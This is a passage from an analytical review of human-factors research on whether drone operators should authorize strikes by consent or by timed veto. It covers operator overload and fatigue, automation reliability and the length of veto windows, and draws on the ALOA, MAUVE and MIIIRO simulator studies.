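The break-even point between consent and veto follows from the formulas given earlier for an operator who judges perfectly but overlooks some proposals. Let *W* be the harm done by a wrongful strike, *M* the harm done by a missed target and *r* the reliability of the automation. Let *q*₁ be the chance of overlooking a proposal under consent and *q*₂ the chance under veto. The expected harm per proposal is *r* × *q*₁ × *M* under consent and (1 − *r*) × *q*₂ × *W* under veto. Veto does less harm only if

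W/M < [r / (1 − r)] × (q₁ / q₂)

The table shows how many times worse than a missed target a wrongful strike can be before consent becomes the better choice.

| Reliability | Operators equally attentive | Operators overlook twice as many under veto |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 49.5 |

For a choice of route, a wrong action may do only a few times as much harm as a missed one, so veto is better even when the automation is only modestly reliable. Many would say that a strike that might kill the wrong people has a ratio of harms above 19, or even above 99, and consent is then better even though the automation is nearly always right.

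Coovert and colleagues' review includes a quality-control experiment that fits this pattern. People relied more on the computer's cues when the overall level of automation was higher. The level made no difference to performance when the cues were valid, but people did better at the lower level when the cues were less valid. The task did not involve aircraft, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not any particular number. If the same mechanism operated in Ruff's simulators, whether an experiment found a difference between consent and veto could depend on how often the aid erred.

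The kind of error matters too. In a 2006 experiment also in the review, Levinthal and Wickens gave operators two or four aircraft and an aid that was 90 percent or 60 percent reliable. The 60 percent aid was prone to either false alarms or misses, and operators did worst with the version prone to false alarms. In a strike system, a proposal to attack an invalid target is a kind of false alarm, and both consent and veto give the operator a chance to stop it. If the computer misses a valid target, the operator has nothing to approve or veto and has to find the target unaided. Two systems with the same overall reliability but different kinds of error could therefore give quite different results in a comparison of consent with veto.

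### Whether checking is quicker than acting

Automation saves time over manual control if checking its answer takes less time than working one out. That was not the case in the trial run with ALOA, where operators took longer with a computer doing the routing than they did under manual control.

Veto is meant to save time compared with consent, but it saves only a little for an operator who checks every proposal. Suppose checking a proposal takes 20 seconds, pressing a button takes 2 seconds, and the aid is 95 percent reliable. Under consent, the operator presses the button for the 95 percent of proposals that are good, so each proposal takes 21.9 seconds on average. Under veto, the operator presses it for the 5 percent that are bad, so the average is 20.1 seconds, about 8 percent less.

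To save much more time than that, an operator has to stop checking proposals. Each check that a veto operator skips saves the full 20 seconds, and nothing goes wrong 19 times out of 20, so the habit is easy to acquire. Operators can also approve without reading under consent, but they still have to find the request and press the button, which may be enough to make them notice what they are approving. The benefit of consent therefore depends on what operators do before they press, which the procedure can't guarantee.

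False alarms also slow checking. In a 2005 simulation by Wickens and colleagues, operators who had experienced many false alarms responded more slowly to every alarm and spent more time looking at the raw data. Slower checking delays good actions under consent, while under veto the countdown can run out and let a bad proposal go through before the operator has finished investigating it.

### How busy the operator is

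When operators have time to check everything, consent and veto should produce nearly the same outcomes. The operator above needs 20 seconds to check a proposal and 2 to press the button, so can handle two evenly spaced proposals a minute under either procedure. At four a minute, some proposals go unchecked, and the default determines what happens to them. Assuming that the operator checks as many as possible and is equally likely to leave good and bad proposals unchecked, the results over 20 minutes would be approximately as follows.

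| Reliability | Consent: good proposals that lapse | Veto: bad proposals that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24 | 1 |
| 60% | 14 | 9 |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate why an experiment with a light workload may find no difference between consent and veto, and why a heavy workload with a good aid can make consent look very slow. Some of the studies that Coovert and colleagues reviewed support the idea that automation matters more to busy people. Parasuraman and colleagues (2005) found that automation features had a greater effect on people controlling teams of ground robots as their workload rose. Wickens and colleagues (2003) found that an automated aid improved target identification more for operators with two aircraft than for those with one.

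By this arithmetic, veto should have matched or beaten consent on simple counts in 2002, when the aid was right at least 95 percent of the time, but consent did better. The calculation assumes that people check equally hard and understand the situation equally well under both procedures, and one of those assumptions was probably wrong. This indirectly supports Coovert and colleagues' explanation that consent keeps the operator in the loop, though a record of what operators looked at before each decision would be stronger evidence.

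### Control over the pace

Another possibility is that consent helps by letting people take the time they need. Ruff and Calhoun describe a relevant experiment on switching between the cameras of two distant aircraft. In the automatic version, the view flew out from the old camera, stayed high above the new aircraft for 2 seconds and then flew in. In the semi-automatic version, the operator could look around from above and pressed a button to start flying in. The researchers concluded that operators should control this middle stage, but warned that the automatic version might do just as well if it stayed high for longer.

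Experiments comparing consent with veto often change both whether silence means yes or no and whether the operator or a clock sets the pace. If consent performs better because a short countdown rushed the veto group, a longer countdown could remove its advantage. Extra time would help much less if consent performs better because having to approve makes people look. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same deadline and vary only what happens when it passes.

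Under both procedures, the computer also proposes the action, which may not be the best division of labour. About a third of the automation studies in Coovert and colleagues' review used a ten-level scale by Endsley and Kaber that separates monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Those studies found that people performed best when they generated and selected the options and the system carried out their choice. In one, joint decision-making by person and computer worsened performance. For a strike, the equivalent would be an operator who picks the target and a computer that does the arming and firing, with no computer proposal to approve or veto.

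## Strike authorizations that expire after 20 seconds

In *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, Lin (2017) gave consent and veto groups the same 20-second limit for each simulated decision about attacking tanks. If the operator did not respond in time, the request lapsed under consent, while under veto the system followed its own recommendation.

A second experiment by many of the same researchers kept the 20-second limit but gave operators far less to do and had them work for two hours. In both experiments, one person supervised four aircraft in the ALOA simulator.

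### One image

When an aircraft passes a target location, it sends back a still picture of terrain with tanks in it. The 20-second limit starts when the picture joins a queue on the operator's screen, before the operator clicks on the entry to see it. Red squares mark the tanks that the automation classifies as enemies. The automation also recommends "Authorize" or "Do Not Authorize", and the operator either accepts the recommendation or chooses the other option.

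Enemy and friendly tanks differ only slightly in body width and gun barrel length, and Lin degraded the images to make the difference harder to see. In the two-hour version, each picture showed two to seven tanks, and the automation marked one to five of them.

Suppose aircraft 3 sends a picture of five tanks. The automation has correctly marked two enemy tanks on the left, wrongly marked two friendly tanks on the right, and missed a third enemy tank in the middle. It recommends "Authorize". The operator is busy answering a question in the chat window and opens the picture with 12 seconds left, less than two and a half seconds per tank. The correct answer is "Do Not Authorize", because the strike would hit the two friendly tanks. The operator cannot authorize a strike on the enemy tanks alone.

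| Operator's response | Result under consent | Result under timed veto |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer to "Do Not Authorize" | No attack | No attack |
| Confirms "Authorize" | Wrongful strike, by commission | Wrongful strike, by commission |
| Does nothing for 20 seconds | No attack | Wrongful strike, by omission |

In MAUVE, the computer's countdown always led to an attack. In ALOA, the automation can also recommend against one, and if the operator then doesn't respond, no attack happens under either procedure. The default therefore matters only when the automation recommends "Authorize".

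The automation marks at least one tank as an enemy in every picture, so each "Do Not Authorize" advises against attacking something it has just marked. A real targeting system would be unlikely to contradict itself like this. An operator who notices the contradiction might reasonably trust the aid less than its record deserves.

In these experiments, approving an attack on friendly tanks lowers accuracy no more than refusing a good strike does, so we can't tell from a fall in accuracy how many wrongful strikes the operators would have caused.

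### An hour with too much to do

Lin recruited 101 psychology students with an average age of 19, who trained for about an hour and then completed an hour-long mission. The automation was right 80 percent of the time. Besides authorizing strikes, the students counted green diamonds in other images, with 30 seconds for each count and again with a recommendation from the automation. They also assigned new imaging tasks to aircraft, approved routes and clicked on unidentified planes. Their least important duties were answering questions, responding to warning lights and radio calls, and checking pairs of digits.

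Lin raised the workload by increasing only these least important duties. The dissertation gives overall rates of 6 tasks a minute at low load and 14 at high load, but its list of the duties that changed implies a much bigger contrast, from 102 events an hour to 820. The number of strike requests stayed the same, so any rise in expired requests came from competition with less important work.

| Measure | Low load | High load |
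|---|---|---|
| Workload as rated by the operator, out of 100 | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Accuracy across both image tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Agreement with the automation on strikes | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Strike requests never opened, per operator | about 6 | 12 |

The figure of "about 6" follows from Lin's averages for all operators and for those under high load. These figures are counts of unopened requests, not neglect rates.

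Overloaded operators mostly coped by leaving strike requests unopened, even though their instructions ranked these requests above all the extra duties. Unopened requests rose by 0.92 standard deviations, while accuracy on the requests they answered fell by 0.49. Perhaps a warning light or a voice on the radio is harder to ignore than a new line in a queue.

Operators neglected an average of 8.9 strike requests and 3.4 counting requests. Strike requests had a shorter time limit and harder pictures, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

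Strike accuracy averaged 75.7 percent over both loads. Accepting every recommendation would have scored about 80 percent, so by this measure the operators made the system slightly worse. Part of the shortfall may be due to the scoring, which counted an expired request as a wrong answer under consent. Operators also got no extra credit for stopping an attack on friendly tanks, though this may matter more than mistakenly refusing several good strikes.

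In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) had expected overloaded operators to save effort by relying more on a fairly reliable aid, but the operators relied on it less, and their agreement with it fell.

The formula in Lin's dissertation could explain some of that fall. Under consent, an expired request stays in the denominator but can't count as agreement. Suppose an operator receives 60 requests and accepts the recommendation in 80 percent of those answered. Agreement is 72 percent if 6 requests expire and 64 percent if 12 expire, although the operator trusts the automation equally in both cases. The formula for veto has no term for expired requests, so this effect should appear mainly in the consent group, but Lin reports no such difference.

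The personality data also suggest that operators actually overruled the aid more often. At high load, people who scored higher for conscientiousness left fewer strike requests unopened (r = −0.285), which should have raised their agreement with the aid. Yet they agreed with it less (r = −0.372). Lin and colleagues think these people wanted to take charge. If so, they gained little, because conscientiousness had no reliable link with accuracy.

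Video game experience predicted performance better. People who rated themselves as skilled at action games made more accurate strike decisions (r = 0.369) and neglected fewer requests (r = −0.285). Men were more accurate than women (79.5 versus 73.1 percent), but the difference was no longer significant once Lin accounted for gaming experience. Practice at dividing attention may have helped the gamers, or people who are already good at it may be more drawn to such games.

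### The same deadline with opposite defaults

About half the students at each load worked under consent and the rest under veto. Lin classifies consent as level 4, but it fits level 5 on the scale described earlier.

Operators left 7.1 requests unopened under veto and 5.1 under consent, averaged over the strike and counting tasks. The difference was small but statistically significant. They also agreed with the automation slightly more under veto (75.6 versus 72.8 percent). Accuracy, workload and stress did not differ significantly between the two procedures.

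The difference in neglect supports the idea that people look more often when nothing will happen unless they act. Under veto, though, ignoring a request is also the easiest way to accept the recommendation, so a busy operator might do it on purpose.

The difference in agreement is less convincing because Lin scored the two groups differently. For example, if one operator in each group received 100 requests, let 10 expire and accepted the recommendation in 70 of the other 90, the consent operator's agreement would be 70 percent (70 of 100). The veto operator's would be 78 percent (70 of 90) if expired requests were excluded, or 80 percent if automatic actions counted as agreement. The observed gap was less than three percentage points, so the scoring alone could have produced it.

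The same scoring tends to understate accuracy under consent. The consent group could therefore have been slightly more accurate on the requests that people answered, even though the two groups' accuracy scores were similar.

The neglect counts also provide a rough value for the break-even formula given earlier. With reliability at 80 percent and the observed ratio of unopened requests, veto does less harm only if

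W/M < (0.8 / 0.2) × (5.1 / 7.1) ≈ 2.9

On these figures, consent is the better choice if a wrongful strike is more than about three times as bad as a missed target. The estimate is rough because it mixes strike requests with diamond counting, assumes that "Authorize" recommendations are as reliable as the rest, and assumes that operators make no mistakes once they open a request, although they clearly did.

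All operators had to approve new routes by consent, so the veto group had to work with both veto and consent. Mixing the two slowed people down in Ruff and Calhoun's experiments, so some of the extra neglect under veto might have disappeared if new routes had also used veto.

### Two hours with too little to do

Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, studied the opposite problem, fatigue from monotony. They gave 131 students a two-hour mission designed to be monotonous, and all of them worked under consent. The mission included 60 strike requests and 60 counting requests, both based on images and both given top priority. With their other duties, operators faced about two events a minute. The automation assigned tasks and planned routes without errors.

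Strike recommendations were right 86.7 percent of the time (about 52 in 60) for one group and 60 percent of the time (36 in 60) for the other. The researchers chose one value above 70 percent and one below because Wickens and Dixon (2007) had found that an aid less reliable than that was worse than none.

The mission tired the operators. Their task engagement, a questionnaire measure of energy, motivation and alertness, fell by 1.31 standard deviations. Matthews reports in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* that eye tracking also showed fatigue. Yet the operators did not become more distressed, and they rated their workload at only 32 out of 100 with the reliable aid and 40 with the unreliable one.

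People who watch for rare or subtle signals usually get worse at detecting them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In simple laboratory tasks, most of the decline occurs in the first 20 to 30 minutes. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first 15 minutes of this experiment, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Negative values mean accuracy fell, and a change of 0.8 in either direction is conventionally considered large.

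| Minutes into the mission | Strikes, 86.7% reliable | Strikes, 60% reliable | Counting, 86.7% reliable | Counting, 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.95 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 | −0.81 | −1.05 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 | 0.18 | −0.39 |
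| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

With the unreliable aid, strike accuracy did not fall below its starting level for the first 45 minutes. It then stayed below that level for an hour and was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes. With the reliable aid, the second-hour decline was shorter and shallower. The worst periods for counting came in the first hour, and performance was better in the second. The pattern fits the theory that sustained attention draws on a limited supply, which harder work uses up faster. Telling blurred tanks apart is harder than counting diamonds, and an unreliable aid leaves more of the work to the operator.

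However, some of the changes in accuracy look more like the result of differences between images than of fatigue. In both groups, counting accuracy dropped after only 15 minutes, recovered, then dropped again. Strike accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both groups between 75 and 90 minutes. Each 15-minute period had only seven to nine strike requests, so a few difficult images could lower everyone's score if all operators saw them at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that the number of events and the aid's reliability varied somewhat between periods.

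The drop of 1.99 is harder to attribute to difficult images alone, because the group with the reliable aid showed no significant decline at that point. But an unreliable aid might have given especially misleading advice on those few images. Shuffling the images for each operator would have separated the effects of fatigue and image difficulty.

Accuracy then recovered fully in the last 15 minutes. Operators could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the end of their routes, and the researchers think this encouraged a final effort. The recovery suggests that at least part of the decline was a loss of motivation, since exhausted people would have struggled to return to their starting level without a rest. Operators might not recover this way on a real mission with no visible end.

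Neglect of both tasks rose irregularly after 45 minutes and did not depend on the aid's reliability. Operators whose aid was wrong on about 24 strike requests let no fewer requests expire than those whose aid was wrong on about 8, although pilot tests had confirmed that people noticed the difference.

Wohleber and colleagues found that operators also relied on the aid less over time at both levels of reliability, but the decline was smaller when the aid was reliable. The decline was clearest for strikes. At first, operators accepted more recommendations than the aid's accuracy justified, and by the end they accepted fewer.

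Learning could explain part of this, as operators with the 60 percent aid had good reason to become sceptical. It doesn't easily explain why people also relied less on an aid that was right 86.7 percent of the time. Matthews suggests they may have been shedding tasks. Judging a recommendation takes effort, and tired people may skip that step and answer from the picture alone. That would be a poor way to save effort, because the aid helped on the difficult pictures.

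Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that distress was the most consistent predictor of accuracy in this kind of work, but that high distress was harmful only when the automation's reliability was low.

### How overload and monotony cause lapses

A strike request can expire because an overloaded operator spends the 20 seconds on other tasks. At high load in Lin's experiment, the extra duties alone produced an event about every four seconds. An alert operator who was trying hard could still fail to reach the picture in time. Engagement with the task rose slightly at high load, and distress also increased.

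In the monotonous mission, operators averaged one event every 30 seconds and usually had time to open a request. Those who let a request expire had probably stopped checking the queue or didn't feel like dealing with the request. Slow reactions are a less likely cause. Matthews describes a driving simulation by Saxby and colleagues (2013) in which people who had been sitting in a fully automated car were the slowest to brake and steer in an emergency. Their average reaction times were still under two seconds, a small part of a 20-second limit.

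The remedies are likely to differ too. Taking away minor duties should help an overloaded operator but could make a monotonous watch worse. In another driving study that Matthews describes, replying to text messages during automated driving made people respond faster to a later emergency, though it also raised their distress. With ordinary driving, texting slowed responses. A small extra task might help a bored drone operator stay alert, but the hundreds of extra events in Lin's high-load condition did not help with strike requests.

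These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments differed in more than workload. Lin's mission was half as long, its automation had a different reliability, and its operators had tasks that ranked above strike requests. Lin also reported the number of unopened requests, while the two-hour experiment reported the percentage, so their neglect figures don't show which condition is worse.

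Hamann et al. (2026), reviewing research on mental fatigue in pilots, note that a lone pilot supervising a highly automated cockpit can develop it through either long, monotonous monitoring or sustained heavy demand. They add that mental fatigue, unlike sleepiness, goes away with breaks. Neither drone experiment gave operators a break during the mission, so they don't show how much one would reduce expired requests.

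### What expired requests would do under veto

The published results do not separate expired requests by recommendation, so the number of wrongful strikes these requests would cause under veto has to be inferred. For the two-hour experiment, the inference also assumes that the operators, who all worked under consent, would have behaved the same way under veto.

The following estimate for 100 expired requests assumes that half carried the recommendation "Authorize", that the automation was equally reliable for both answers, and that every incorrect "Authorize" would have led to a wrongful strike.

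| Automation reliability | Consent: wrongful strikes | Consent: missed targets | Veto: wrongful strikes | Veto: missed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 0 | 50 | 7 | 7 |
| 80% | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 0 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The missed targets under veto are valid targets that the automation wrongly recommended leaving alone. The figure for wrongful strikes may be somewhat too high, because an "Authorize" recommendation can apparently also be incorrect when the automation has marked only some of the enemy tanks, and approving it would not necessarily hit anything friendly.

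At high load, Lin's operators left an average of 12 strike requests unopened in an hour. With 80 percent reliability, that would lead to about 1.2 wrongful strikes per operator under veto, compared with 6 missed targets and no wrongful strikes under consent. At low load, veto would lead to about 0.6 wrongful strikes. Operators left more requests unopened under veto than under consent, so figures based on the average of the two groups probably understate the danger of veto.

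In the two-hour experiment, operators neglected about as many requests with the unreliable aid as with the reliable one. If they neglected as many under veto, expired requests would lead to three times as many wrongful strikes with the 60 percent aid as with the 86.7 percent aid. People may distrust a poor aid and overrule it more often when they look at its advice, but this wouldn't prevent wrongful strikes on requests they never open.

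## How the length of the time limit affects decisions

An operator given 20 seconds to stop a strike rarely has all 20 to check the target, because some pass before the operator notices the announcement and more may go on other requests. The designer directly sets only the time limit. How soon the operator notices the announcement depends on how busy and alert the operator is, and how long the check takes depends on how hard the target is to judge.

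### When a veto comes in time

A veto stops the strike only if

N + Q + C + R ≤ W

where *W* is the veto window, *N* is the delay before the operator notices the announcement, *Q* is the time then spent on earlier requests, *C* is the time needed to check the target, and *R* is the time it takes to respond. The same condition applies to consent, with *W* as the time before the request lapses, but an operator who is too late then loses a target instead of letting a strike through.

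Suppose four aircraft announce strikes at the same moment, each with a 30-second window. The operator notices immediately, needs eight seconds to check each target and takes almost no time to respond. The first three checks end at 8, 16 and 24 seconds, but the fourth would end at 32, two seconds after the aircraft has fired. With a 20-second window, the operator finishes only two checks in time, so shortening the window by a third doubles the number of unchecked strikes from one to two.

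The next table shows how many of the four checks the operator finishes before the window closes. The time of eight seconds per check is assumed rather than measured.

| Window | Notices at once | Notices after 5 seconds | Notices after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 seconds | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Extra time helps only if it allows another complete check. Vetoes also use up time. If the first three targets are all invalid and each veto takes two seconds, the third veto comes at exactly 30 seconds.

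Delays of 5 or 10 seconds are realistic for a busy operator. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, found that Air Force cadets took an average of 8.5 seconds to deal with an unidentified aircraft when supervising three vehicles and 11.9 seconds when supervising five. This was their highest-priority task and required no judgment, only a click and a typed code word. An operator who started 11.9 seconds into a 20-second window would have just enough time for one eight-second check.

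Operators who check their displays at intervals are especially likely to run out of time to veto when the window is short. For example, an operator who looks at the strike queue every 40 seconds and needs ten seconds to check and veto a target would have to look within the first 20 seconds of a 30-second window. If announcements arrive at random, that happens half the time. With a 20-second window, the operator would have to look within the first ten seconds, which happens a quarter of the time. A 50-second window would always be long enough for a single request.

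If requests keep arriving faster than the operator can check them, a longer window only delays the first expiry. For example, if one arrives every six seconds and each takes eight to check, 200 arrive in 20 minutes and the operator can check at most 150. The backlog keeps growing, so requests eventually expire however long the window is. Longer windows therefore help with short bursts of work, but sustained overload requires fewer requests, quicker checks or more operators.

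A longer time limit also leaves more requests on the screen. If four requests arrive each minute and the operator answers none, two are open at a time with a 30-second limit and four with a 60-second limit. Some operators might use the extra time to put off a decision and then forget it.

The calculations so far assume that the operator checks at a constant speed. In practice, an operator facing four countdowns might hurry, spending 7.5 seconds on each target in a 30-second window or 5 seconds in a 20-second one. The neglect rate would then be zero under both limits, because no request would expire. Any harm from the shorter window would appear as wrong decisions, so an experimenter who counted only expired requests would miss it.

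The reason for a veto can also arrive after the countdown has started. If intelligence withdraws a target ten seconds before the aircraft fires, the operator has ten seconds to act, even if the countdown began at 30 seconds. In that case a longer countdown gives no extra time to respond.

### The limits in the drone simulators

The table includes limits on tasks other than strikes, because operators had to divide their attention among all of them.

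| Simulator and task | Time allowed | What happened if the operator did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE, automatic arming and firing (Mitchell and colleagues) | Up to 30 seconds before each step | The computer armed or fired the weapon |
| MAUVE, firing by hand (Mitchell and colleagues) | A 20-second firing window | No attack |
| ALOA, strike authorization under consent (Lin; Wohleber and colleagues) | 20 seconds | The request lapsed, with no attack |
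| ALOA, strike authorization under veto (Lin) | 20 seconds | The system followed its own recommendation, which could be to attack or not |
| ALOA, counting symbols under consent (Lin; Wohleber and colleagues) | 30 seconds | The request lapsed |
| MIIIRO, warning light (Nelson and colleagues) | 10 seconds | The operator failed the task, with no effect on any strike |

The shortest limit, ten seconds, applied to the task least related to weapons. When a light turned from green to yellow, the operator had to click on it and copy a number sequence, which stood in for a short checklist. This task ranked fourth among the operator's five, and it doesn't show whether people can judge a target in ten seconds.

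Comparing the 30-second veto in MAUVE with the 20-second veto in ALOA also reveals little about the effect of the time limit. A MAUVE operator could act on a message withdrawing the target, whereas an ALOA operator had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The experiments also had different participants and counted different errors, so we can't tell how much of any difference in results came from the ten-second difference in time limits.

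Comparisons within ALOA don't isolate the effect of the time limit either, because the strike and counting tasks also differed in difficulty. The same 20-second limit can be too short for an overloaded operator and more than enough for a bored one.

None of the experiments in the table varied the veto window while keeping the strike task the same. A direct test would give comparable operators identical requests with windows of, say, 10, 20 and 40 seconds. It would need to record both when each operator first looked at a request and when they answered, to distinguish a late look from a slow check. Including some targets that become invalid during the countdown would also help.

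### Pilots approving plans under time pressure

The best evidence that time pressure weakens consent comes from a study of airline pilots. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not refuse or correct the automation's proposed actions.

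The conflicts were of two main types, which Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, defined as follows:

- In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another rule or constraint, or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one.
- In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want. It may do too little, too much, or the right task in the wrong way.

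Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, on the assumption that the aircraft will approach from another direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to respect those limits. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed and has no reason to check whether the altitude limits were deleted.

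A strike proposal could have either type of conflict. An attack on a withdrawn target would be a goal conflict. An implementation conflict might arise if the operator approved a valid strike but the computer routed the aircraft through a threat area. The second problem may be harder to notice because the target the operator was asked to approve is correct.

Pilots' comments and performance suggested to Olson and Sarter that the systems gave poor feedback and that pilots had trouble predicting what the automation would do. Time pressure probably makes both problems worse. Olson cites a research review which found that people under time pressure use less information or treat it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy. An ALOA operator in a hurry might, for example, rely on the red squares around the tanks and spend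 less time comparing the gun barrels.

Opening the right display doesn't guarantee a proper check either. In another simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Researchers measuring neglect would count even the pilots who missed the error as having attended to the problem.

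If time pressure also leads drone operators to approve bad strikes, a short limit may reduce the advantage of consent over veto even when no request expires. Some advantage may remain, because hurried operators also misjudge targets under veto, and requests they never open are still safer under consent.

In Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to missed conflicts. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction. The effect of distrust is more surprising, since one would expect it to make people check more carefully. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had used it less and so knew less about what to expect from it, but that is only a guess.

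Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which time pressure made pilots worse at detecting problems with clearances sent as digital messages (data link). When a system loaded these clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice that an instruction to "descend" gave a higher altitude, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot they wrongly thought was faulty. This appears to be the same research as Olson and Sarter's, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

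Each pilot was responsible for one aircraft and was not deciding whether to attack. Their results make it likely that rushed operators would approve more bad strikes, but a designer can't use those results to estimate how many errors ten more seconds would prevent.

Pilots in real cockpits can also be slow to notice a problem. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its crew accepted an unplanned approach that left them little time to prepare. They entered the wrong radio beacon, and the aircraft began turning back almost the way it had come. According to Olson, the crew took nearly a minute to notice the turn, about twice the length of a MAUVE countdown.

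### When there is no time for a check

Other aviation systems have time limits similar to those in the drone simulators but require much less of the person. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) compares several of these systems.

| System | Warning time | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS, which warns of collisions with other aircraft | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with a response due within 5 seconds | The pilot |
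| EGPWS, which warns of collisions with the ground | 40 to 60 seconds for a caution, 20 to 30 seconds for a warning | The pilot |
| Auto-GCAS, which prevents combat aircraft from hitting the ground | A "pull-up" warning before the computer steps in | The pilot, or the computer if the pilot doesn't respond |

A ground warning gives a pilot 20 to 30 seconds, about as long as the veto windows in MAUVE and ALOA. But the pilot can start a practised manoeuvre without first checking whether the warning is correct. An operator with a strike request can do much less in that time, because they have to decide whether the computer is right, possibly with several other requests open.

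Like a timed veto, Auto-GCAS acts if the person does not respond. Inagaki argues that automatic action may be essential when time is short and the person may not respond. This argument is strong for Auto-GCAS because an unnecessary climb usually does far less harm than hitting the ground. A short deadline does not justify automatic action in the same way when a wrongful strike would do far more harm than a missed target.

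Delay can sometimes be dangerous too. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a naval officer who coordinates a ship's air defence. If the officer is overloaded, friendly aircraft may receive their orders too late to stop an attack that damages or sinks the ship. The officer could also fail to call off a weapon aimed at an airliner. Giving the officer more time would reduce the danger to the airliner but could increase the danger to the ship.

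Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied people's trust in a system that could change its own level of automation and take over decisions when time was short. Trust fell when the system made mistakes, and also when people disagreed with it and it was right. When it took safety actions without letting people intervene, trust held steady if the system was perfectly reliable but tended to fall if it was highly, though not perfectly, reliable.

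Moray, Inagaki and Itoh returned to the subject in *Adaptive Automation, Trust, and Self-Confidence in Fault Management of Time-Critical Tasks* (2000), which considers people's confidence in themselves alongside their trust in the automation. Managing a fault differs from approving an attack because the reason to act quickly is to keep a system safe. The 1999 trust ratings also don't measure how well people decide at different time limits. They do suggest that operators may lose trust in a system that is usually right if the veto window is too short for them to check whether they agree before the system acts.

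## What happens as the number of vehicles grows

When Nelson and colleagues raised the number of aircraft from three to five, operators found enemy tanks just as well but got worse at almost everything else. The 24 cadets practised until they could do every task without a mistake, then each did one eight-minute mission with three aircraft and one with five. Their tasks, in order of priority, were to identify unknown aircraft, accept or reject new routes that the computer proposed, pick out enemy tanks in images, respond to a warning light within ten seconds, and count symbols on the map to recall afterwards.

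| Measure | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly targeted | 92% | 92% |
| Warning-light tasks completed | 91% | 71% |
| Time to deal with an unidentified aircraft | 8.48 seconds | 11.87 seconds |
| Time to accept or reject a new route | 6.10 seconds | 7.70 seconds |
| Workload as rated by the operator (higher is harder) | 4.17 | 6.96 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The result for tanks did not change. Cadets also seem to have remembered the map symbols less well with five aircraft than with three, making between two and three mistakes on average instead of about one.

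A commander who looked only at targets would conclude that the two extra aircraft had not hurt performance. Combining the tasks into one mission score doesn't help much. If targets counted for 80 percent of the score and the warning light for 20 percent, a 20-point loss on the light would lower the total by only 4 points, from 91.8 to 87.8. Operators can also keep a score up by spending their time on the tasks worth the most points, which moves the losses to tasks worth few.

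Those losses matter for timed veto because the warning-light task is the most similar to it. In both, something changes on the screen, and the operator fails by not responding in time. The share of lights that cadets failed to deal with rose from 9 to 29 percent. Cadets would presumably pay more attention to a strike countdown than to the lights, which ranked fourth out of five tasks. But they were also 3.4 seconds slower on their top-ranked task, a delay equal to about a sixth of a 20-second veto window.

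The 92 percent is the share of enemy tanks that the cadets selected, so it also leaves out an important kind of error, the selection of friendly tanks. Wrongful strikes could have become more common without affecting the figure. Nelson and colleagues mention a time limit only for the light, so cadets could probably leave an image in the queue until they had time for it. If each image had expired after 20 seconds, they might have selected fewer enemy tanks.

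Experiments with the same simulator have produced different results for smaller numbers of aircraft. Draper and colleagues (2003) found no significant difference between two aircraft and four, except in combination with other variables, but operators in Ruff and colleagues' 2004 experiment did worse with four. Nelson and colleagues suspected that an emergency, such as a fire or a missile hit on one aircraft, might reduce the number an operator could sensibly supervise to two or three.

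### Missiles and search munitions

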